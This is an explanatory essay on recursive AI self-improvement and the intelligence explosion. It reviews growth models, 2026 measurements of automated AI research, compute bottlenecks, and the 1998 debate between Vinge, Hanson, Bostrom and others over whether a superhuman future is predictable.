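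Finally, the AI industry can sell AI services and spend the proceeds on chips and researchers to build better AI. The systems help fund this work even when they do no research. Good anticipated something like this when he predicted that the achievements of people and machines working together would attract large grants for further development. Yudkowsky described a related view, which he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, for some time the world economy will contribute more to AI research than any single AI contributes to its own improvement, because one AI among more than seven billion people would add only a tiny fraction of the total.

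These loops could stop for different reasons. A seed AI might run out of improvements it can make in software, a company whose researchers use AI tools might have more results than its staff can check, and an industry could lose its customers. Evidence that one loop is running is therefore only weak evidence about the others. For example, the fact that an industry doubles its spending every year does not show that any of its systems can design a better system.

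### Learning, tools and AlphaEvolve

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a useful test case for where self-improvement begins. Given only the rules of chess, it started with random moves and played against itself, adjusting its neural network after each batch of games. Within hours it was stronger than the best existing chess program. Each version of the network produced better games for training the next, so the process involved feedback.

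In 1959 Good wrote that an organisation with an aim learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. He called the method for making these changes a type II procedure, and a system could also learn by improving that method. AlphaZero improved its procedure for choosing moves, but its human designers had fixed the type of network, the way it searched through moves and the rule for adjusting the network, and none of these changed over millions of games. Nothing that AlphaZero learned about chess could help anyone to build a better learner. It could still be called self-improving because its games helped to make a better player, but so could nearly any program that learns by practice.

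Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a computer can run, fall outside the definition for a different reason, which is that they are not AI systems. They do fit the part of the definition about self-improvement, since programmers have used compilers to build better compilers for decades.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is clearly a machine that improves machines. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose changes to a computer program. An automatic test scores each new version, and the system keeps the best ones as starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind applied it to a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve made the routine 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

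A 1% cut would save one day in a training run of a hundred days. If each of ten successive generations of Gemini found a further 1%, the tenth would train in about 90 days. This is still self-improvement, since a system built on Gemini changed part of the process that makes Gemini. The change made the trained model cheaper to produce but no more intelligent. The company could, however, use the savings to train a larger model. AlphaEvolve also had an advantage that much AI research lacks, because a computer can time a routine and check its output without a person having to judge whether the result is interesting.

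### How much AI research was automated in 2026

By 2026 the leading companies were publishing figures for the share of their own work that AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it measures the quantity of code, not its difficulty.

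The company's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. It estimates the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning work the company labels AL4, where people still supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The company acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. If those models overstate Claude's part in a project, the estimated share will be too high, and a change in how much they overstate it could also distort the trend.

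Even an accurate figure for the share of projects Claude leads can be misleading. Suppose researchers at a company used to lead all of its hundred projects a month. If Claude makes small projects so easy that the company starts 35 more each month and leaves them to Claude, Claude's share becomes 26%, although people still lead a hundred. The additional projects may be valuable, or they may be ones that nobody previously thought worth doing.

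In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) said on 6 September that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

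All three claims describe AI working with human researchers, rather than a program that rewrites itself without human help. Some of the work that Claude leads may approach the design of a successor. But the claims do not meet the condition that Salamon and Bostrom proposed, because none shows an AI that is better at AI design than the team that built it.

Outside evidence is scarcer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two case studies can't establish how often this happens, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger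 models. But the results suggest that an AI can take over the engineering in a research project well before its conclusions satisfy the people who know the problem best.

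## When self-improvement becomes an explosion

The companies' figures show that AI systems help to build better AI systems, but not how fast this process will go. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to achieve. Researchers usually express the question as an equation:

dA/dt = gA^φ

Here A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and g sets the pace at the start. The returns exponent φ measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, because A rises by a smaller percentage each year. If φ is 1, growth is exponential, because A rises by the same percentage each year. If φ is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A becomes infinite at a definite date.

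If A starts at 1 and g is 0.1 a year, capability initially grows at 10% a year, whatever the exponent.

| Years from start | A if φ = 0.5 | A if φ = 1 | A if φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The explosive curve is hard to recognise early on. Halfway to the date when it becomes infinite, it has reached 4 and the exponential curve has reached 2.7, so anyone with only a rough measure of capability could mistake one for the other.

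"Each gain brings the next one sooner" describes an explosion only if each gain is a doubling of A. Equal steps can come sooner even when growth is slower than exponential. With φ at 0.5, A takes 8.3 years to rise from 1 to 2 but only 6.4 to rise from 2 to 3. Its second doubling, however, takes 11.7 years, longer than the first. With φ at 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years and the second 4.1.

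So much depends on how people measure A. Since general intelligence has no agreed measure, much recent work lets A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much thinking it gets from a given stock of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this describes an explosion in the amount of machine labour, not in intelligence. The laboratory with a million average researchers would get ten million of them, but they would be no more intelligent than before.

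Ord explains that modellers don't take the date when the equation reaches infinity literally, and typically expect the equation to stop describing the system before then. Until it does, it might fit well over a very wide range of capability, though only for a short time. The date is useful mainly as a deadline by which something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips or a physical limit on computation, has to slow growth. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), friction in natural systems typically slows growth long before that point and produces an S-shaped curve.

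Some economists have concluded that φ cannot be above 1. Sandberg describes a paper that rules out any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or starts from zero at a particular date in the past. The second condition also excludes every φ below 1. On the φ = 0.5 curve above, for example, A was zero twenty years before the start. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg objected that a simplified model of a complex process can describe the present well without holding for all time. He is surely right, since a straight line can describe how a child grows even though the child won't keep growing that way forever.

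### Infinity on a Friday in November

The best-known curve of this kind describes world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted an equation to population estimates covering about two thousand years. In their *Science* article, *Doomsday*, population equals roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. (The exact formula raises the number of years to the power 0.99.) The equation makes population infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, when the number of years left reaches zero. That date is also von Foerster's 115th birthday, so the article was not entirely serious.

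In the terms used here, φ was about 2, because the percentage growth rate rose in proportion to population. Sandberg summarises a plausible mechanism, modelled by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a larger population contains more inventors and their inventions support a larger population. This loop has the same structure as self-improvement, although it involves no machines.

The curve stayed fairly close to the real population through 2000. It gives 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion, and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. By 2020 it was far too high, giving about 27 billion when there were 7.8 billion. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date when the curve reaches infinity, it gives 1.7 trillion, while the world has about 8.3 billion people.

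Population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, mostly because couples chose to have fewer children, not because of a famine or a crash. Sandberg dates the departure from hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, to the 1970s, and reports one interpretation that parents began to invest more in each child. Technology kept improving, but the improvements no longer sped up population growth. This link in the feedback loop weakened half a century before the population was projected to become infinite, and two thousand years of population figures had shown no sign that it would.

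The same could happen with AI. A well-fitting explosive curve shows that a feedback loop has been running, but it doesn't show that every step in the loop will continue. Even though the population curve failed, the world's population still more than doubled after 1960.

### Faster designers

Good's argument was about machines that think better. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a loop that needs only machines that think faster. As Ord presents it, the speed of computers doubles every two years while people design them. AI researchers then take over the work, and because they run on the computers they design, each doubling makes them twice as fast too. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

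2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 calendar years,

by which time speed is infinite. Yudkowsky used the same series in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. By the designers' own clocks nothing accelerates, since every project takes two years. This is the speed explosion, and because each doubling takes half as long as the last, φ is 2.

Among other things, the sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each took one and a half times as much thought as the last, the doublings would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each took twice as much, the designers' extra speed would only offset the extra work, and computers would keep doubling in speed every two years. Ord notes that chip designers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep up the pace.

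It also assumes that everything speeds up together. The designers may think a thousand times faster, but a factory still has to make the chips. If manufacturing always took three months, the time between generations could shrink towards three months but no further. Speed would then double about four times a year, growing sixteenfold annually without ever becoming infinite.

Ord shows more generally that if a feedback loop's generation time, the time it takes to go round once, has any fixed minimum, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain on each round. Suppose φ = 2 and g = 1 a year, with A starting at 1. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the same gains arrive once a year, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, which is far faster than exponential growth but still finite. Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation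 times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Halving the time on each round is quick enough, but generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are not, because their sum grows without limit.

Ord concludes that, once we account for generation times, an explosion by default grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite at a finite date. That makes explosive speed easier to defend, because the months it takes to make chips rule out reaching infinity by some date, but not a sixteenfold gain every year.

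### Proportionality and recalcitrance

Chalmers set out the most careful philosophical version of the argument in 2010. His premises run through his three levels of machine intelligence, from the average human level (AI) to above the best human (AI+) and far beyond (AI++):

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

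Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers also allowed that AI might take centuries to arrive.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Chalmers supported with a proportionality thesis that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer is also a 10% better designer, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 25 generations the latest machine is nearly eleven times as intelligent as the first, if intelligence can be measured in that way.

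The thesis does not specify how long a generation takes. If each generation took a year, intelligence would grow by 10% a year, so φ would be 1, and the eleven-fold gain would take 25 years. This might well produce AI++ eventually, but it would not be an explosion unless the generations got shorter or the percentage gains got larger. Chalmers discussed the speed explosion, in which the generations get shorter, but that is an additional argument with its own assumptions.

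He also considered that the gains might shrink, with a 10% improvement making possible only a 5% improvement next time. He thought the opposite more likely, because small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing important. But this example is weaker than it looks, because few of the many able people who have lived since Turing have contributed as much. This suggests that his advantage came partly from working when the idea was ready to be found.

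In his 2014 book, Bostrom expressed the same considerations as an equation, in which the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to jump once a system passed a crossover point and contributed more to its own improvement than people did.

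The fraction is true more or less by definition, so the kind of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. Suppose that the system does all the work and that optimisation power is proportional to A. If recalcitrance stays the same, φ is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance doubles whenever A doubles, growth is linear. Growth is explosive only if recalcitrance falls as A rises, which is a demanding condition. Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level, for example if a project had plenty of spare hardware or lacked only one key insight. But low recalcitrance need not fall further as A rises, and finding a single missing insight would produce only one jump.

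### Hanson's objection

In the 1998 debate over Vinge's concept, Hanson disputed the assumption that improvement stays equally hard. He thought some people imagined an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task never gets harder, the engineer completes it a little sooner each time, and its intelligence goes to infinity within a finite time. But engineers make the easy improvements first, so the task gets harder. Students learn how to learn, but later years of schooling still add less because schools teach the most valuable ideas early. Computers had made chip engineers more productive for decades, but chips did not improve any faster because they had become harder to design.

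Hanson also distinguished a one-time gain from a faster growth rate. If an economy growing at 3% a year gains 10% from faster calculation, it becomes 10% larger than it would have been, then keeps growing at 3%. On this view, a mind that thinks faster is a cheaper way to produce certain things. Growth stays faster only if something keeps producing such gains.

Vinge answered with an analogy. Natural selection tests ideas by trying them out in the world, people test them thousands of times faster by imagining the results, and machines could run such simulations faster still. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the email discussion, took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and raised two problems. First, progress had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, processors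 had since become vastly faster, but progress, measured by economic growth, had hardly accelerated.

These facts weaken Vinge's version less than they seem to. The long acceleration shows that progress can speed up without faster brains, for instance because there are more of them, but it doesn't show that faster brains would make no difference. Twentieth-century computers did calculations for researchers, not the research itself. If research is slow because a person has to decide what to calculate, faster calculation helps little until a machine can make those decisions.

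Yudkowsky developed a similar reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. He argued that the history of technology shows only what people achieved with brains that never improved. Chip engineers sustained steady exponential progress as the work got harder, but that progress did not improve their own brains. If it had, growth would have been faster against the same rising difficulty. He compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission sets off more than one other on average and dies away if it sets off fewer. Similarly, self-improvement becomes an explosion if each improvement makes possible more than one further improvement of the same size.

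Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that self-improvement might become an explosion. Natural selection enlarged and reorganised our ancestors' brains over a few million years, and he saw no sign that each further step in ability took dramatically longer. That is some evidence against steeply rising difficulty, but selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, whether or not they increase intelligence, and much of what people can do that apes can't comes from culture. Yudkowsky treated how the returns to self-improvement change as an open problem, and he called for formal models that could be checked against history.

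Later measurements bear out Hanson's premise that progress gets harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort. But the products of those industries did not do the research, whereas a better AI system may also be a better AI researcher. It remains unclear whether the difficulty of the work or the supply of machines to do it will grow faster.

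### Measuring the returns to research

Researchers now try to answer this with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The number λ describes what extra researchers achieve. If they often duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1, and twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much progress. The number β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

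Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes dA/dt = A^(1−β) × A^λ, apart from a constant, which is the growth equation with φ = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β or, in the form researchers usually give, if r = λ/β exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent φ itself, so his values are not comparable.)

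Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025 through Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last lies entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of about 1.25, which Ege Erdil and colleagues found for software in fields such as computer vision and chess.

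As an illustration, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so φ is 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

The calculation is less reliable than the figure of five weeks suggests. If continued, the same series reaches infinity after about 19 months, so the model must fail by then, only two months after the tenfold speed-up. The result also depends on λ and β separately, not only on r. Halving both would leave r unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months. A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since it implies that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress, and Jones's model normally assumes that λ is at most 1.

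Chan and colleagues list several ways in which the estimates of r could be wrong. Computing power grew very quickly during the period the estimates cover, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have needed larger computers. If so, r would be lower when the supply of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which could cause an error in either direction. It is also unclear whether any number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, and if they can't, a gain in ability is worth more than the same gain in numbers.

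### Whether chips would hold the loop back

All these estimates assume that AI researchers can make progress without more computing power. But AI research consists largely of experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than it has now, most of the researchers might be left waiting to run their experiments.

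How much a shortage of chips would slow self-improvement depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution, economists' term for how easily one input can replace another. If it is high, a laboratory short of chips can compensate by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If it is near zero, more thinking is little use without more experiments, and vice versa.

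Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so an explosion could go ahead on existing chips. The alternative version accounted for frontier experiments growing with the largest models. In that version, the elasticity of substitution between the two was about zero, so extra thinking alone might not be enough. The researchers warn that their data are limited, especially on wages and research computing.

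The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what works in a very large model by testing it in a small one. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. But some improvements are only apparent at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains with little computing power and large gains with a lot. If experiments must grow with the largest models, more efficient software doesn't solve the problem. Training runs and experiments would both need less computing power, in the same proportion, so companies could train larger models that need larger experiments.

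Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in an appendix, in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to take advantage of it. Automated researchers could then discover many excellent algorithms, but capability would still stop rising until somebody built more data centres. They add that existing algorithms may favour large scale only because companies expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to look for anything else. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for other kinds of algorithms.

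Training adds to the delay from chips. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, which sets the kind of minimum generation time that Ord's result is about. Companies could partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one. Ord discusses work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on AI systems that shorten their own training, and expects such gains to reach a limit. In July 2026, he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't start an intelligence explosion, though he did not dismiss the possibility.

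More chips could come from the commercial loop, in which earnings from AI pay for better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in one of their models and think it could sustain an acceleration even where research alone could not. The loop is slower, though, because factories, power supplies and data centres take time to build.

### Has progress begun to accelerate?

AI progress has sped up by at least one measure. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. Chan and colleagues report that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. In an explosion, the doubling time would have to keep falling. Two averages, each taken over years, can't show whether it is still falling or dropped once and then levelled off,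 the kind of one-time change Hanson described. Chan and colleagues call the progress of the last few years "rapid but largely steady".

Even a falling doubling time would not prove that AI was causing the acceleration, since companies might simply be putting more into the work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff numbers at leading companies have been growing by a factor of two to three each year, and the world's supply of AI chips has been growing slightly faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning it would continue with no further growth in human labour or computing power. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term for any AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months, and they think it requires self-sustaining acceleration.

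Cunningham's team break the loop into three links and multiply their strengths. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They put the link from effort to algorithms at about 1, because research effort and efficiency had both roughly tripled each year. They put the link from algorithms to capability at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the link from capability back to effort must be stronger than 1/6.5, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

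Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The paper therefore puts the productivity gain at about 9% for each point, compounded, though it describes the staff's estimate as very likely too high. On these figures there was no self-sustaining acceleration.

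The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, across the whole process of making a model, improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below 9%, so the condition is met. But surveys of technical workers have found productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is just 4% a point. The 9% is also an average, and the return may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return on those points would have been above 15%. In a METR (2026) note on an earlier version of the paper, two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

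There are signs that the return is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that the company finds the work useful. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Forecasters were more doubtful a year earlier. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8%.

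A self-sustaining acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a hundred times cheaper still leaves $50.5 million, so overall efficiency can never quite double. Progress in the improvable half might look like the start of an explosion for a while, especially to people measuring that half.

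The acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. AI systems learn most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and the tuning of algorithms, and the self-improvement loop needs these abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in these narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than one across everything people find useful. AI research would then speed up sharply, but AI might improve slowly or not at all at work that depends on slow experiments or on judgements nobody knows how to score.

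## Unpredictability as a claim about what observers can know

Someone who knew exactly how fast AI would improve could still not know what the improved systems would do. Vernor Vinge made this ignorance central to the singularity in an opinion article for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He calls the article his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In its main passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding".

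Vinge presented this as a practical problem for science fiction writers. He wrote that they could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. But a novelist has to describe daily life in detail, and so needs to know much more about the future than a forecaster, who might make a useful prediction only about whether anyone will still be alive.

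Ten years later, in his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that these writers "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations reached it soon. In 1998, Robin Hanson quoted Vinge as claiming elsewhere that people would understand posthumans (the superhuman beings of the future, whether machines or enhanced people) no better than goldfish understand people.

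Vinge made the claim in its strongest form in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kevin Kelly for *Wired* in about 1995. He said he used the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

### Too fast, too different or too many

One reason to expect unpredictability is that change may become too fast to follow. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, the singularity is a time when technology changes so quickly that people are overwhelmed by trying to keep up. But people can often foresee the result of something that happens too fast to follow. For example, someone who drops a glass can't track the pieces as it shatters but knows they will end up on the floor. Damien Sullivan, who took part in the 1998 discussion, added that rapid change would overwhelm only people who didn't adapt along with it. Hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society are bewildered,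 but the people who build new technology adapt as they go, and he saw no reason why they would lose track of it.

Another reason is that the new minds may be too different to understand. Vinge gave this reason in a 2001 interview with *Locus* magazine, saying that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. This could be true even if change were slow. If a superhuman mind took a century over each decision, people would have plenty of time to think but might still be unable to predict what it would decide.

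There may also be too many possible outcomes to predict which one will occur. In 1998 Vinge wrote that the form the world would take after superhuman intelligence arrived was entirely open, and that his own speculations about it often conflicted. This kind of unpredictability doesn't require speed or intelligence. For example, a lottery machine that draws six balls from 49 has no intelligence, but it can produce about 14 million results.

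The claim also varies in strength. The weakest version is that forecasts will be worse than they are now but still better than guesses. A stronger version is that people can predict broad outcomes but not details, as a forecaster can say that Paris will be warmer next July than next January but not whether it will rain there on 14 July. The strongest version is that no forecast will be better than a guess.

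Neither the speed of change nor the number of possible outcomes can support the strongest version of the claim, that the future is wholly unknowable. Fast change gives people less time to correct their forecasts, which makes the forecasts less accurate but still of some use. A lottery has millions of possible results, yet anyone can calculate the odds and predict that nearly every ticket will lose. Vinge therefore had to rely on the difference between human and superhuman minds, and his critics mostly attacked that part of his argument.

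### Steering, fog, physics and insects

Much of this criticism dates from 1998, when Hanson published comments from thirteen people, along with Vinge's replies, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. One of them, Nick Bostrom, thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means that people not only know little about the world after the singularity but also cannot find out more. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, for example by choosing a careful design over a reckless one, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did.

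An unwelcome consequence doesn't make a claim false, so Bostrom also needed examples of things people could predict. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He gave no reason, but the obvious one is that matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. He also thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic reasoning would let people predict some of their behaviour.

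Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was to predict the future from the values of the superintelligence. He argued that its creators can influence what it values, and that its technology will be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. A forecaster who knew what the creators wanted could therefore predict roughly how the world would end up. He called this the track hypothesis, because history would run along one of a few tracks, each ending in the state that best satisfies a particular value. The forecaster would still lack many details. She might know that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, but be unable to work out which physical structures would do so or imagine what the pleasure would feel like.

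The weak point is the assumption that the machine will share its creators' values. Bostrom accepted that they might give it unintended values by accident, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. He thought a superintelligence could want only to turn the universe into park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would choose to build one. People could build one by accident, though, and if such accidents are common, knowing what the creators want is little help in predicting what they will get.

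Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison because it assumes that minds stand on a single ladder and that no creature can understand another one much higher up. He thought the important division was between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that can't. Goldfish don't understand people because they don't understand anything abstractly, but people can think abstractly, so they can probably grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than their own. If that required new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us. His example was quantum computers, which people had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious thought. He didn't think a wall blocked our view of the future, and wrote that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

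This is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand superhuman minds, but understanding an explanation is different from foreseeing what it explains. Physicists in 1890 were intelligent enough to understand quantum mechanics, and some of the younger ones later learned it, but none of them predicted it. Someone would also have to be willing to give the explanation, and to give it in time. Hanson accepted that new kinds of mind might make the future somewhat harder to foresee, so he did not dispute the weakest version of the unpredictability claim.

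Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and he described a superhuman creature that would partly support Hanson's view. Its top-level consciousness might be not much deeper than a human's, but it would draw on a vast number of lesser processes. It would therefore resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might be able to talk to it and follow its reasoning, though they couldn't check its intuitions.

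Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, argued that a prediction can be uncertain as long as it gives some possibilities a higher probability than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people could give it a very high probability. By this standard, the future is wholly unpredictable only if nobody has grounds to think any possibility more likely than another. Any reliable law that rules something out is therefore enough to refute the strongest version of the claim that the future is unpredictable.

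Nielsen pointed to several such laws in physics. Einstein's theory of relativity makes it very likely that no machine will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. The second example especially helps his case because it shows that people can discover a limit on all future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

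He found other limits in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. One problem, called Succinct Circuit Value, asks for the output of a circuit from a compressed description of it. A description that fits on a page can stand for a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the visible universe, and no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently, however clever its program. (Nielsen said that the proof also covers quantum computers, but for those the limit is something researchers strongly suspect and have not proved.)

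Nielsen conceded that limits like these were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Knowing that no future government will send messages faster than light doesn't help predict whether governments will exist. Vinge replied that he had once suggested, perhaps through a fictional character, that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. This was a bold prediction about a world he also called unknowable, and he accepted that Nielsen had found clear exceptions to it.

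The discussion then moved to an email list, where Hal Finney took up the popular comparison of people to insects. Insects may understand nothing, he wrote, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world, including people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and since some humans do try to catch butterflies, the model is right on this point. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived among people. Finney concluded that people might also predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought.

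Finney's example is enough to refute total unpredictability, but the things people could predict about posthumans might not be the ones that decided whether people survived. Insects are good at predicting people who behave like an older danger. Butterflies flee from a hand because their ancestors lived among animals that tried to eat them. Nothing in their past prepared them for a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, which is at least as great a threat to them as a net.

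### "Qualitatively less understandable"

In his replies to the comments, Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim. But he now defended a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable. By 7 September Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", "though he for some reason still likes to use that word". On 16 September Vinge wrote, in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

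Hanson found it hard to object to this wording. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that it is very difficult to envision what our descendants might become over the next billion years. Vinge's view was radical because he expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman AIs. From then on, Hanson argued with him mainly about timing, and so about explosive speed.

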